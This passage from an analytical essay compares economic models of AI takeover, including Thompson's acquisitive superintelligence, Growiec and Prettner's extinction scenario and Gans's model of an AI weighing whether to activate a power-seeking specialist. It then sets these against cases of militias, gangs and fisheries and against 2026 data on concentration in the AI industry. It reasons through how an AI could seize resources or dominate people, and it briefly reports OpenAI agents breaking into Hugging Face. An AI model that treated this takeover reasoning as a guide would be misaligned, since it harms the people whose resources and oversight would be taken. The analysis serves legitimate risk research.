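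Economists seem to have published little in reply to Thompson. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, welcomed the paper as a serious model but did not assess it, saying the point was to build up a literature. Growiec and Prettner, who released the first version of their paper months before Thompson's came out, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a similar system. In their model, an AI that has taken over and doesn't care about people puts all energy and materials into its own goal, and people die out at once.

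The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about human work. In the automated economy that Growiec and Prettner describe, machines can do every job, and human labour eventually adds almost nothing to output. Anything people consume is then a loss to the system, which makes R larger than T. Thompson assumes that people remain a useful source of zinc. Neither paper can settle which assumption is more likely, because that depends on how cheaply future machines can do human work. Thompson's assumption seems most likely to hold early on, while chips and robots are scarce and the system still needs people to build more of them. A patient system might spare people during that period and remove them afterwards.

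In online comments, Growiec says he expects AI systems to seek resources and control by default, whether or not they have any further goal. Such systems would closely resemble Thompson's acquisitive superintelligence. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he also fears that people could lose rights and welfare once nobody needs their skills. He adds that competition could push firms to automate even the chief executive's job, because a human chief executive would slow everything else down.

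### Whether a system could trust its own creations

A superintelligence might never get the power to rob people if it was afraid to build the systems it needed. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) bases this argument on the "jungle" economy, a model that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2007. Ordinary economic models assume that people trade, but in the jungle a stronger agent takes what it wants from a weaker one without any loss to itself, and the weak can't join forces. If an AI in this model is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything.

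This version of the jungle has a fixed stock of resources and no future periods. The AI therefore has no later harvest to protect, so Thompson's reason for restraint does not apply.

Gans then assumes that the AI must use resources to become stronger. It robs the weakest person first and uses the proceeds to become strong enough to rob the next. For example, it goes ahead if robbing the next person brings in 10 units of resources and the extra strength uses up 3. If this remains profitable all the way up to the strongest person, the AI ends up with everything.

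But Gans doubts that an AI could do all this. He assumes that it can improve only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. A paperclip-making AI that switched on such a specialist would have the same problem people have with AI. The specialist would be stronger and have different goals, so it would take the paperclip maker's steel to gain yet more power. The paperclip maker foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off. It still creates research AIs, which Gans assumes can't seize anything. The paperclip maker therefore can't steal resources and has to trade for them, so people are no worse off for its existence.

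Thompson's superintelligence holds back because it needs people, while Gans's holds back because it can't control its own creations. So only Gans's reason for restraint could still protect people if machines were better than them at everything.

Gans considers whether an AI might write better instructions for its creations than people can, such as telling the specialist to gather power, hand over the resources and then stop. He replies that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it would keep going in case more power was needed. But the paperclip maker might accept some risk. Suppose it has 10 tonnes of steel, and a loyal specialist would bring it 100. If the specialist has a 15% chance of being loyal, switching it on brings in 15 tonnes on average. That is more than the 10 it already has, so an AI that cares only about how many paperclips it makes should take the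 gamble.

The assumption about specialists also looks weaker than it did in 2018. General-purpose AI models can now do research and break into computers, so an AI that another AI created to do research might also be able to hack. Gans concedes that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, because it would then have no separate creation to fear. He says his paper is not a call for complacency.

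The paperclip maker's caution also would not stop others from switching on a power-seeking AI. A government could do so to dominate its rivals, or a company to win a race.

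## What militias, warlords, gangs and fisheries show

No AI system has yet ruled a population, so nobody can test Thompson's or Gans's arguments directly. Olson's theory is easier to test, because armed groups still seize villages and city streets, and fishing fleets deplete waters that nobody controls. But these actors are human and mostly small. A militia may control a few mines, or a gang a few city blocks, and a stronger force could remove either.

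### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

The Congolese government lost control of much of the country's east during the wars of the 1990s, and many armed groups moved in. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used two jumps in mineral prices to find out when such groups settle down. His surveyors spent about a week in each of 239 villages. They interviewed households in private and worked with elders and miners to reconstruct each year's events in the villages and at 411 mines from 1995 to 2013.

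Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs about 20 kg a day and porters carry it out in sacks, so anyone who blocks the path can see it and take a share. In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2 and manufacturers rushed to buy coltan. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold is easier to hide, because a miner might find ten grams on a very good day and can swallow it. Its price rose sharply after 2006, reaching up to six times its earlier level by 2012. Events abroad caused both price rises, so Sánchez de la Sierra could treat what the armed groups did next as a response to them.

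Violence rose first, and in 2000 the share of coltan areas attacked went up by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. But the groups that won coltan mines often stayed. They set up customs posts, taxed the ore as it left and guarded the miners, especially near airstrips from which traders could fly the coltan out. When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived. They couldn't find the gold, but they could sell permits to dig for it and tax the food people bought with it.

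The effects were moderate. When the coltan price doubled, Sánchez de la Sierra's combined measure of taxation, control and protection at the mines rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a median mining area to about the 56th percentile. When the gold price doubled, a similar measure in the villages rose by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a median village to about the 63rd percentile.

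Armed groups fought over coltan and settled at the mines when the ore became more valuable, which supports Olson's account of why bandits settle. But the ore wasn't running out, so the case doesn't fit the idea that rivals exhaust a resource until one of them takes over.

Residents gained under some armed rulers but not others. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by the cattle households acquired, the weddings they held (which require a costly bride price) and how many people moved into the village. Compared with having no stationary bandit, rule by a militia raised this measure by 0.24 standard deviations, and rule by Congolese army units running private rackets raised it by 0.32. Armed groups from outside the area, such as the Rwandan-backed RCD, brought no measurable benefit.

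Militias might have chosen villages that were doing well. To account for this, Sánchez de la Sierra also looked at villages that militias and the RCD left after a peace agreement in 2003. His estimate of the benefit from militia rule then rose to 0.71, while his main estimate for the RCD stayed close to zero.

| Who ruled the village | Share of 615 periods of rule | Periods in which households called the ruler legitimate | Years in which this type of group guarded the mines it held |
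|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | 67% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | 62% |
| Outside group | 37% | 17% | 62% |
| Congolese army unit | 26% | 69% | 69% |

Outside groups guarded mines as often as regional militias did, but the people they ruled were no better off than people with no stationary bandit. Sánchez de la Sierra thinks the rulers' aims explain the difference, since militias and the army were at least supposed to protect the population. Aims can't be the whole explanation, though, because the benefit from militias came from the regional ones, which often had weak ties to the people they ruled and which few households called legitimate. He found no clear benefit from village militias, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone.

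The survey also relied on people's memories of events up to twenty years earlier, and cattle and weddings are rough measures of safety and wealth. A village without a stationary bandit might have lived peacefully under its traditional chief, so the survey doesn't always compare stationary bandits with Olson's roving ones.

A related study tested what happens when a settled bandit loses his future income. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, reports that by 2009 armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting various remote villages. A military operation then left them unable to keep collecting taxes. A later version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, reports that the rebels turned to plundering the people they had previously preferred to tax. Olson's reasoning about tenure predicts this.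 Where the government negotiated with rebels instead, Henn and colleagues found no increase in plunder, but the talks damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

### Fleets that move on

Fisheries face roving bandits similar to Olson's. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, a two-page article by Berkes, Hughes and colleagues in *Science* (2006), warned that fishing can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. According to UMaine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*, these bandits are distant harvesters and buyers who have no local connection to a fishery and so no incentive to conserve it. A small local stock may disappear before anyone notices the problem, according to the excerpts in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006).

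Suppose a bay holds 100 tonnes of fish and the stock grows by 10% a year. A village that controlled the bay could take 10 tonnes a year indefinitely. A visiting fleet that took only 10 tonnes would leave the other 90 for the next fleet, so it takes everything and sails on. If it has nine other bays to visit, its catch won't fall for years.

Maine's green sea urchins suffered something similar. Japanese demand created a large fishery there in the late 1980s, and the catch peaked at around 40 million pounds in 1993. It fell by about 90% over the next fifteen years. Most of the divers were local and had to live with the result, but the buyers could go elsewhere.

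The Science article is a short policy argument, so it can't show how often fleets behave this way. Where they do, rivals over-exploit what they share, as the herding example predicts. But no rival then takes over, because a depleted bay isn't worth controlling. An AI company that spoils the internet has no other internet to move to, though its investors can move their money to another industry.

Berkes and colleagues wanted institutions with broad authority and a global perspective. They also recommended giving individuals or communities rights over a fishery, and setting up restraints before the stock is in danger. A community can hold such rights without a ruler, as the villages Ostrom studied did.

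Secure ownership doesn't guarantee conservation either. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner may profit by wiping out a slow-growing species. In the example, an owner who sold all 100 tonnes and invested the proceeds at 15% a year would earn the value of 15 tonnes a year instead of 10.

### Gangs and police in Medellín

In Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, armed groups keep order on streets that the state also polices. The city is prosperous and has about as many police per resident as Los Angeles. Yet roughly 350 small gangs, known as combos, operate in nearly all its low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and, in 2019, surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

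Many combos punish thieves, break up fights and settle quarrels between neighbours. In 31% of the neighbourhoods in the survey, residents said the combo responded to such problems more often than the state did. Businesses that bought its protection typically paid about $2 a week, or 3% of their profits. City taxes took about 6%, and businesses were twice as likely to call the taxes too high. But about half of the respondents expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay the combo.

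Blattman and colleagues found that residents reported more gang rule on blocks closer to police stations and municipal offices, the opposite of what we would expect if gangs fill a gap left by the state. In 1987, the city redrew its districts, which left some blocks further from their police station and municipal offices than similar blocks just across the new border. Over the following decades, the city nearly tripled the number of police per resident, so the closer blocks had more of the state nearby. Across more than 500 pairs of blocks, residents of blocks that were 400 metres closer to the state reported about 24% more gang governance. They also reported about 11% more state governance, though that difference could be due to chance.

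Gang leaders offered an explanation. Most of their money comes from selling drugs, and a quiet street gives the police less reason to visit. Blattman and colleagues turn this into a model in which a gang chooses how much to govern. Let π be what the gang could earn from drugs and other rackets if it fully controlled a block. A little more state presence lowers the price residents will pay for the gang's protection by γ, which discourages the gang from governing. It also raises the value of governing as a way to protect π, by λ for each unit of π. As long as additional governing brings diminishing returns, the gang responds to the state by governing more if

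λπ > γ

For example, if γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01, the gang governs more when π is above 50 and less when π is below 50. In a common version of the model, λ is positive only where the gang already governs more than the state. That may be why gangs rarely try to rule rich neighbourhoods, where the state has long been strong.

The survey results fit this account. Gangs near places likely to become profitable drug markets responded most strongly to the state's presence, while gangs far from them hardly responded. Gang leaders said that governing well won them loyalty, but Blattman and colleagues found no evidence that it did. Near drug markets, people on blocks closer to the state thought less of both the gang and the state. No block-level record of gangs exists from before 1987, so nobody can rule out that the new borders happened to follow some earlier difference between the blocks. An earlier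 version of *Gang rule* describes an experiment in which the city increased its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, and gang rule didn't decrease there either.

Medellín shows that armed groups can keep order, but it gives little support to the case for a dominant actor. The city's gangs, called combos, protect residents partly to keep away the police, a stronger force that could arrest them. Blattman and colleagues contrast the combos with gangs in El Salvador, which had almost no retail drug trade to protect from the police, and which extorted residents but gave them little or no order in return. A dominant actor that nobody could arrest wouldn't need to protect residents to keep the police away.

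The combos also coexist within long-standing borders. Between 17 and 19 larger criminal organisations supply them with drugs and help to contain their conflicts. This arrangement resembles order among several actors more than rule by one.

### When a ruler is worse than bandits

Some economists doubt that people gain when a bandit settles down permanently. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) find that a self-interested king can leave people poorer than organised banditry or anarchy would, even if he protects them.

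Suppose a farmer grows 10 sacks of grain, loses 3 to bandits and keeps 7. A king drives out the bandits and builds a road, which raises the harvest to 12. But his tax collectors know where the farmer lives and take 6 sacks, so the farmer keeps only 6. The king has increased output but made the farmer worse off. Moselle and Polak are pessimistic even about a king who lives a long time, so patience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. They also suggest that poverty may cause statelessness, rather than the other way round. That would fit eastern Congo, where armed groups set up their customs posts once the coltan was worth taxing.

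Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, show how a ruler could also reduce output. Each farmer divides his time between working and guarding his crops. If he spends a share x of his time guarding, he saves a share x of his harvest from bandits and ends up with x(1 − x) of what he could grow by working full time. He keeps the most, 1/4, by splitting his time equally. A ruler with soldiers and tax collectors is harder to resist, so the same guarding saves only x² of the harvest. The farmer then keeps the most by guarding for two thirds of his time, which leaves him with 4/27, about 40% less than under anarchy. Total output also falls below the level under anarchy if the ruler needs more than a sixth of the population for his elite guard.

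As in Olson's theory, the ruler would gain by promising to take less, but nobody could hold him to it.

Competition between rulers doesn't help these farmers, because they can't leave. Each lord hires warriors to defend his land and seize more. As long as lords earn more than farmers, new lords keep appearing, until fighting has brought output back almost to its level under anarchy. Small self-governing villages would be best for the farmers, but in Konrad and Skaperdas's examples these villages devote so much to defence against the lords that their members would be better off as the lords' subjects.

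Grossman, in *Make us a king*, is more favourable to kings. He finds that if robbery is effective enough, everyone is better off with a king, including the would-be robbers, even though the king cares only about enriching an elite. Much of the disagreement is about whether bandits or kings are better at taking things. A king can do little further harm if bandits already take nearly everything, but he can do a lot if farmers can hide most of their grain from bandits but not from tax collectors. None of these models can settle which situation is more common, though the Congo results suggest that both kinds of ruler exist.

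### Stalin, Mao and the trouble with stability

Tyler Cowen has objected to Olson's theory on the grounds that Stalin and Mao sought power more than revenue. Both men controlled their countries for decades, which under Olson's theory should have given them a strong interest in keeping people alive and productive. Yet millions starved in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, and tens of millions starved in China's famine after 1958.

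A defender can reply that power costs money. Olson argued in *Power and Prosperity* (2000) that Stalin was an exceptionally effective tax collector because he kept basic wages very low but paid bonuses for extra work, so people still had a reason to work hard even though the state took most of what they produced. Forcing peasants onto collective farms also made their grain easier for officials to see. The state collected about 11 million tonnes in 1928 and about 23 million in 1931, when the harvest was slightly smaller. Stalin could spend that revenue on factories and weapons while the peasants who grew the grain went hungry.

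This reply works less well for the Great Terror of 1937–38, when Stalin's police shot roughly 680,000 people, including many experienced officers and engineers. The original model assumes that a ruler doesn't have to do anything to keep power. A defender could add that a frightened ruler kills possible rivals to stay in power longer, even though he loses some revenue by doing so. That may well be true of Stalin, but if every massacre can be explained this way, the theory no longer predicts that a secure ruler will treat people well, because we can't tell beforehand how much killing he will think his security requires.

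Mao's famine may owe more to bad information. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on those reports. A ruler who wanted only revenue could have made the same mistake, especially if his officials were too frightened to correct him.

Critics also accuse Olson of contradicting himself about stability. In 1993 he praised rulers who expected to stay in power, but in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) he had argued that long periods of stability let lobbies and cartels accumulate and slow economic growth. He thought Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945 partly because dictatorship, defeat and occupation had removed such groups.

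The two claims are compatible, because a secure ruler has a large stake in the whole economy, while a lobby with a tiny stake uses the same decades of stability to organise. But Olson never established which effect would be stronger in the long run. He thought Soviet managers gradually learned to collude against the centre and keep resources for themselves, so even a stationary bandit's control over his revenue can weaken with time.

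### What carries over to AI

The Congo results suggest that an AI actor's behaviour would depend partly on which kinds of wealth it could see. A large data centre is like coltan, because nobody can hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. An algorithm is more like gold, because an employee can memorise it and leave. A government that wanted a share of AI wealth would therefore find data centres easier to tax and guard than algorithms.

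If most people worked, traded and banked through one actor's AI systems, that actor would also have a record of nearly everything they earned. It would then have a reason to protect their income, as Congolese armed groups protected coltan mines. But it could take more of that income, because in Konrad and Skaperdas's model people keep only what they can defend or hide. And it might neglect people if it found something easier to tax. When coltan prices rose, armed groups in Congo dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in nearby villages.

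An AI company that expects a rival to overtake it next year has less reason to look after its customers this year. A government could weaken that reason further by cutting off the company's ordinary income while leaving it in control of powerful systems, much as the Congolese operation ended the rebels' taxes but left them their guns. The police in Medellín had a different effect, perhaps because gangs could protect their drug income by keeping the streets quiet. Pressure on an AI company may work better if it still gains from behaving well.

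The ruler's aims may matter most when the ruler is an AI system. Outside groups in Congo guarded mines without making households measurably better off. An AI system that wanted chips could likewise protect power stations and factories from sabotage, and we could infer little from that about whether people were benefiting. The armed groups in Congo also needed miners to dig, and the gangs in Medellín needed customers, so we can't learn from either study how a ruler treats people once it needs nothing from them.

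## Whether AI capability is gathering in one actor

As of December 2026, AI capability is concentrated in a few American companies, but not yet in one. These companies make nearly all of the most capable models, and none has stayed far ahead of the others. The degree of concentration also depends on the measure, since one company can lead in test scores while another earns more, and both may rent their computers from competitors.

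### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

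Those figures are for models, so they include times when OpenAI replaced its own best model. The lead looks much more stable if we count companies instead. In Epoch AI's table of scores, six models in turn took the lead after GPT-5 between August 2025 and June 2026. Five were OpenAI's, and the other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for 23 days. Globaia, whose online dashboard uses the same index, counts 12 changes of leading company since March 2023.

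OpenAI's margins during its run were too small to amount to dominance. In June 2026, its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score was more than ten points wide. The leader also depends on the kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 and set a record in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Software engineering could matter more for a lasting lead, since a lot of AI research consists of writing software.

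Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five models overall, but five companies, one of them Chinese, each came first in at least one of the nine tests.

The leaders were still close in November, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis ranking only at its most expensive setting. At a cheaper setting, the leading models tied at 62.

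### How far the followers trail

Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI at first put the average lag at three months. In a May 2026 update, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson put the average since January at four months. The lag may have grown since then. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 152.7 on the index, a score Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

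The gap between open-weight models and the leader looks wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its ranking so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it. The best open-weight model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The makers of open models may have tuned them to the public tests. But Artificial Analysis replaced several tests at the same time, and the new tasks may have been harder for those models.

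The 12-point gap understated how far downloadable models trailed, because it was based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was not yet available to download. The best models that people could download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader. Someone who wants to leave a closed supplier has to choose from these models.

How much a customer loses by leaving depends on the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic a lot of money. Yet business users increasingly seem to want the strongest models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that between April and November 2026, requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for its frontier models and 1.4-fold for all its models. OpenAI studied only its own customers, so we can't tell how many of them would accept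 an open model if OpenAI raised its prices.

Countries are much further apart than companies. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. The United States also has more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and its share is growing, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

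The American government could therefore become dominant while American companies still compete with one another. Other governments have started to worry about this. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Britain began assessing what it would lose without American models, partly because the United States had temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5.

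### Computing power and revenue

A company could pull ahead by acquiring computing power faster than its rivals. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

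If computing prices stayed the same, Anthropic's share of the world's computing capacity would rise by about a fifth each year, while OpenAI's would fall by about a tenth. A company whose share started at 10% and grew at Anthropic's rate would need more than eight years to reach half. But computing usually gets cheaper, so Anthropic's share may be rising faster than this, and OpenAI's may be falling more slowly or even rising.

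Much of that computing power belongs to other companies. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026), a summary of the company's application to sell shares, reports that Anthropic has contracts worth about $637 billion with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register, which points out that some of these suppliers are also competitors. Google and SpaceXAI both make rival models. They would lose a huge customer if they cut Anthropic off, but Anthropic is not dominant if its rivals own the computers it uses.

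Revenue was the best evidence in 2026 that one company might be pulling ahead. At the start of the year, Anthropic was earning $9 billion a year, or 30% of the roughly $30 billion that it and OpenAI earned together. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic was earning $65 billion of their $105 billion, or 62%.

Then Anthropic's growth slowed. Its revenue rose by about 145% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Its annualized revenue reached $81 billion in October, about 25% more than at the end of July. Revenue across the AI industry had grown 4.2-fold in a year, or about 27% every two months. If the industry kept up that pace, Anthropic's share of industry revenue stopped rising after July and may have fallen. Several of these figures come from press reports, so small differences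 may not mean much. *Understanding AI* suggests that some customers switched to OpenAI.

The consumer market has become less concentrated. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* reports that ChatGPT's share of daily AI app users fell from 41.8% in January 2026 to 30.7% in September, while Claude's rose from 1.4% to 14.9%.

### Prices, takeovers and shared investors

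A dominant supplier could raise its prices and keep its customers. In November, Anthropic instead charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it had for Fable 5.1. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2. The price had just fallen, and Google and Alibaba were selling cheaper models, so collusion is a less likely explanation for the matching prices.

Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, who found that spending on AI barely grew in August and September because prices fell while use kept rising. The biggest customers, who account for most of the spending, were getting discounts rather than being locked in. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, mostly American businesses. Low prices also don't rule out later dominance, since a company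 may sell cheaply until its rivals give up.

Two takeovers in 2026 combined companies that did different kinds of work. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would give the leading chip designer a major site for sharing open models. SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models. OpenAI said in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Neither deal removed a leading model developer, but a company that controls chips or a popular tool can put rivals that need them at a disadvantage.

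*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that such integration could add to existing concentration in chips, data centres and models. Circular financing, in which a company invests in a customer that then spends the money on its products, could do the same. Freedom Bunker describes a less direct case, in which the investment firm Coatue backed both Cursor and Anthropic while Cursor was paying Anthropic for its models. Some of Anthropic's revenue may therefore have come from its own investors. Shared investors could also give apparent rivals less reason to compete.

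### What public rankings leave out

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and the company sells it only to organisations it has verified. Two companies could therefore rank equally even if one had much better tools for attacking computers. A company could also use a new model in its own research for months before anyone else saw it.

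OpenAI has published some evidence about its unreleased models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi discusses the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. By this measure, GPT-6.2 was far better than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's next internal model was better still.

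OpenAI therefore had something stronger than its public models, but we can't tell whether its rivals did too without the same figures from them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants all developers to use the measure. thezvi likes the idea but notes that companies divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

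### Whether AI is making the lead last

A hidden model would matter most if it helped its owner build the next one faster. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by the company's own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that the system needed human help on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

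The share of work that AI leads doesn't directly measure how fast research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up would be smaller if Claude took time to do its share or people had to redo some of it.

AI systems may also be better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth finding. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and companies have since released stronger models.

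Faster research widens a company's lead only if its rivals speed up less. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and AI then makes its research 1.5 times as fast and its rival's 1.2 times as fast. In a year, the leader does 18 months' worth of research at the old pace and the rival does 14.4, so the gap grows from 3 months' worth to 6.6. If both work 1.5 times as fast, the gap stays at 3 months' worth, but the rival can reach the leader's current position in two months instead of three.

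The gap would keep growing only if the extra research produced AI that sped up the leader's research still further. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that such feedback loops were "not currently strong enough". The close releases in November fit that judgement, though one company could still be ahead with models it hasn't released.

### The exchange between Baker, Douglas and Amodei

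In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide with the American government who could use very powerful AI.

Anthropic's chief communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, also replied on X, and Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight". But Baker added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard something similar and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public statements. That explains why the rumour spread, but it isn't evidence that Amodei said it.

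In his reply, Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate power "structurally". He attributed this to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power. He thinks open-weight models help only a little, because whoever has the most chips can still get the most out of them. His remedy, as in his November proposal, is rules that spare smaller companies, and he cited California's SB 53, which exempts those below a $500 million threshold.

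Kahn reports that Amodei said this was different from predicting that only one or a few companies would exist. David Sacks pointed out that Amodei never directly addressed the remark Baker had attributed to him. Sacks also objected that powerful AI is too dangerous to centralise, and accused Amodei of thinking it too dangerous to distribute.

Amodei's argument about scaling supports a weaker conclusion than the one Baker had heard, because scaling can leave several companies in business. Only one would be left if the leader's advantage grew faster than rivals could raise money.

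### Escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay prompted by the exchange, discusses how quickly an actor would have to grow to become a hegemon (roughly, a dominant actor). An actor's chances depend on how much power it has, how fast it is gaining more, how readily the others would join forces against it, and how strong they would be together. The actor reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before the others can recognise the threat, organise and respond.

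A small calculation makes the race clearer. Suppose a coalition of everyone else would have C units of power and the rising actor has P. If the actor's power relative to the coalition's doubles every d months, it draws level after

d × log₂(C/P) months

If an actor's rivals are together five times as strong as it is, and it doubles its relative power every year, it will match their combined power in about 28 months. If it doubles its relative power every three months, it will match them in about seven months. A coalition that takes a year to form would stop the slower actor but not the faster one.

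The essay supports this with Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which all expanded quickly until their enemies combined. Even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against Hitler. But rivals who have time don't always form a lasting coalition. The Chinese state of Qin grew stronger for more than a century before it conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. They had made several alliances against it, but these kept collapsing.

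The essay names three possible signs of a coalition against Anthropic. Meta had started a price war, the largest AI companies had made a joint show of support for open-weight models, and the American government had clashed with Anthropic over who was in charge. But Meta had its own reasons to cut prices and would probably have done so without a coalition. The essay also argues that Anthropic prevailed in its disputes with the government because its technology was indispensable. If so, the clash is better evidence of Anthropic's strength than of anyone's ability to restrain it.

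So far, Anthropic's rivals have not needed much of a coalition. In the essay's scenario, a company grows from about $10 billion in yearly revenue in 2025 to tens of trillions within four years. To reach even $10 trillion, its revenue would have to double about every five months. Anthropic's revenue doubled every two and a half months from January to July 2026, but its growth after July implies a doubling time of six to nine months. Growth could speed up again, and revenue is only a rough measure of power. The five large technology companies that Understanding AI tracks spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, nearly three times Anthropic's annualized revenue in October.

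A commenter on the essay doubted that the hegemon would be a country, and expected a fast transition to leave the developer, or perhaps no human, in charge. The essay's author agreed that a fast transition favours companies, but thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic stay evenly matched, the most likely hegemon is a group inside the American government together with a few important developers.

### What has caused the concentration so far

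Money and chips explain the present concentration better than the herding example, in which over-exploitation could drive out weaker rivals. Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Understanding AI, and few companies could match either sum. The most advanced chips come mainly from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, so a newcomer with enough money may still have to wait for them.

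Data costs little compared with computing. Anthropic now spends more than six times as much on computing each quarter as it agreed to pay in its 2025 settlement over pirated books. Even with free data, a newcomer would still have to pay most of the total cost.

Accidents haven't removed a leading company either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which went to the top of Epoch AI's index. Nvidia bought Hugging Face after the attack, but published reports contain no evidence that the attack forced the sale.

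Over-exploitation seems most likely to increase concentration when the resource is public trust. Understanding AI reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after many candidates had campaigned against data centres. If new laws made data centres much harder to build, newcomers would find it harder to compete with the companies that already had them, but there would still be several of those companies.

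### Measurements that would show a lasting lead

The most useful figure would be how long another company takes to match each new leading model on private tests. Outsiders would have to measure from when the leader begins using the model internally, because a company might gain six months' advantage before releasing anything. If that time grew from two months to four, then eight, the leader's advantage would be growing. Seventeen changes of lead in 28 months wouldn't be reassuring if most were one company replacing its own models.

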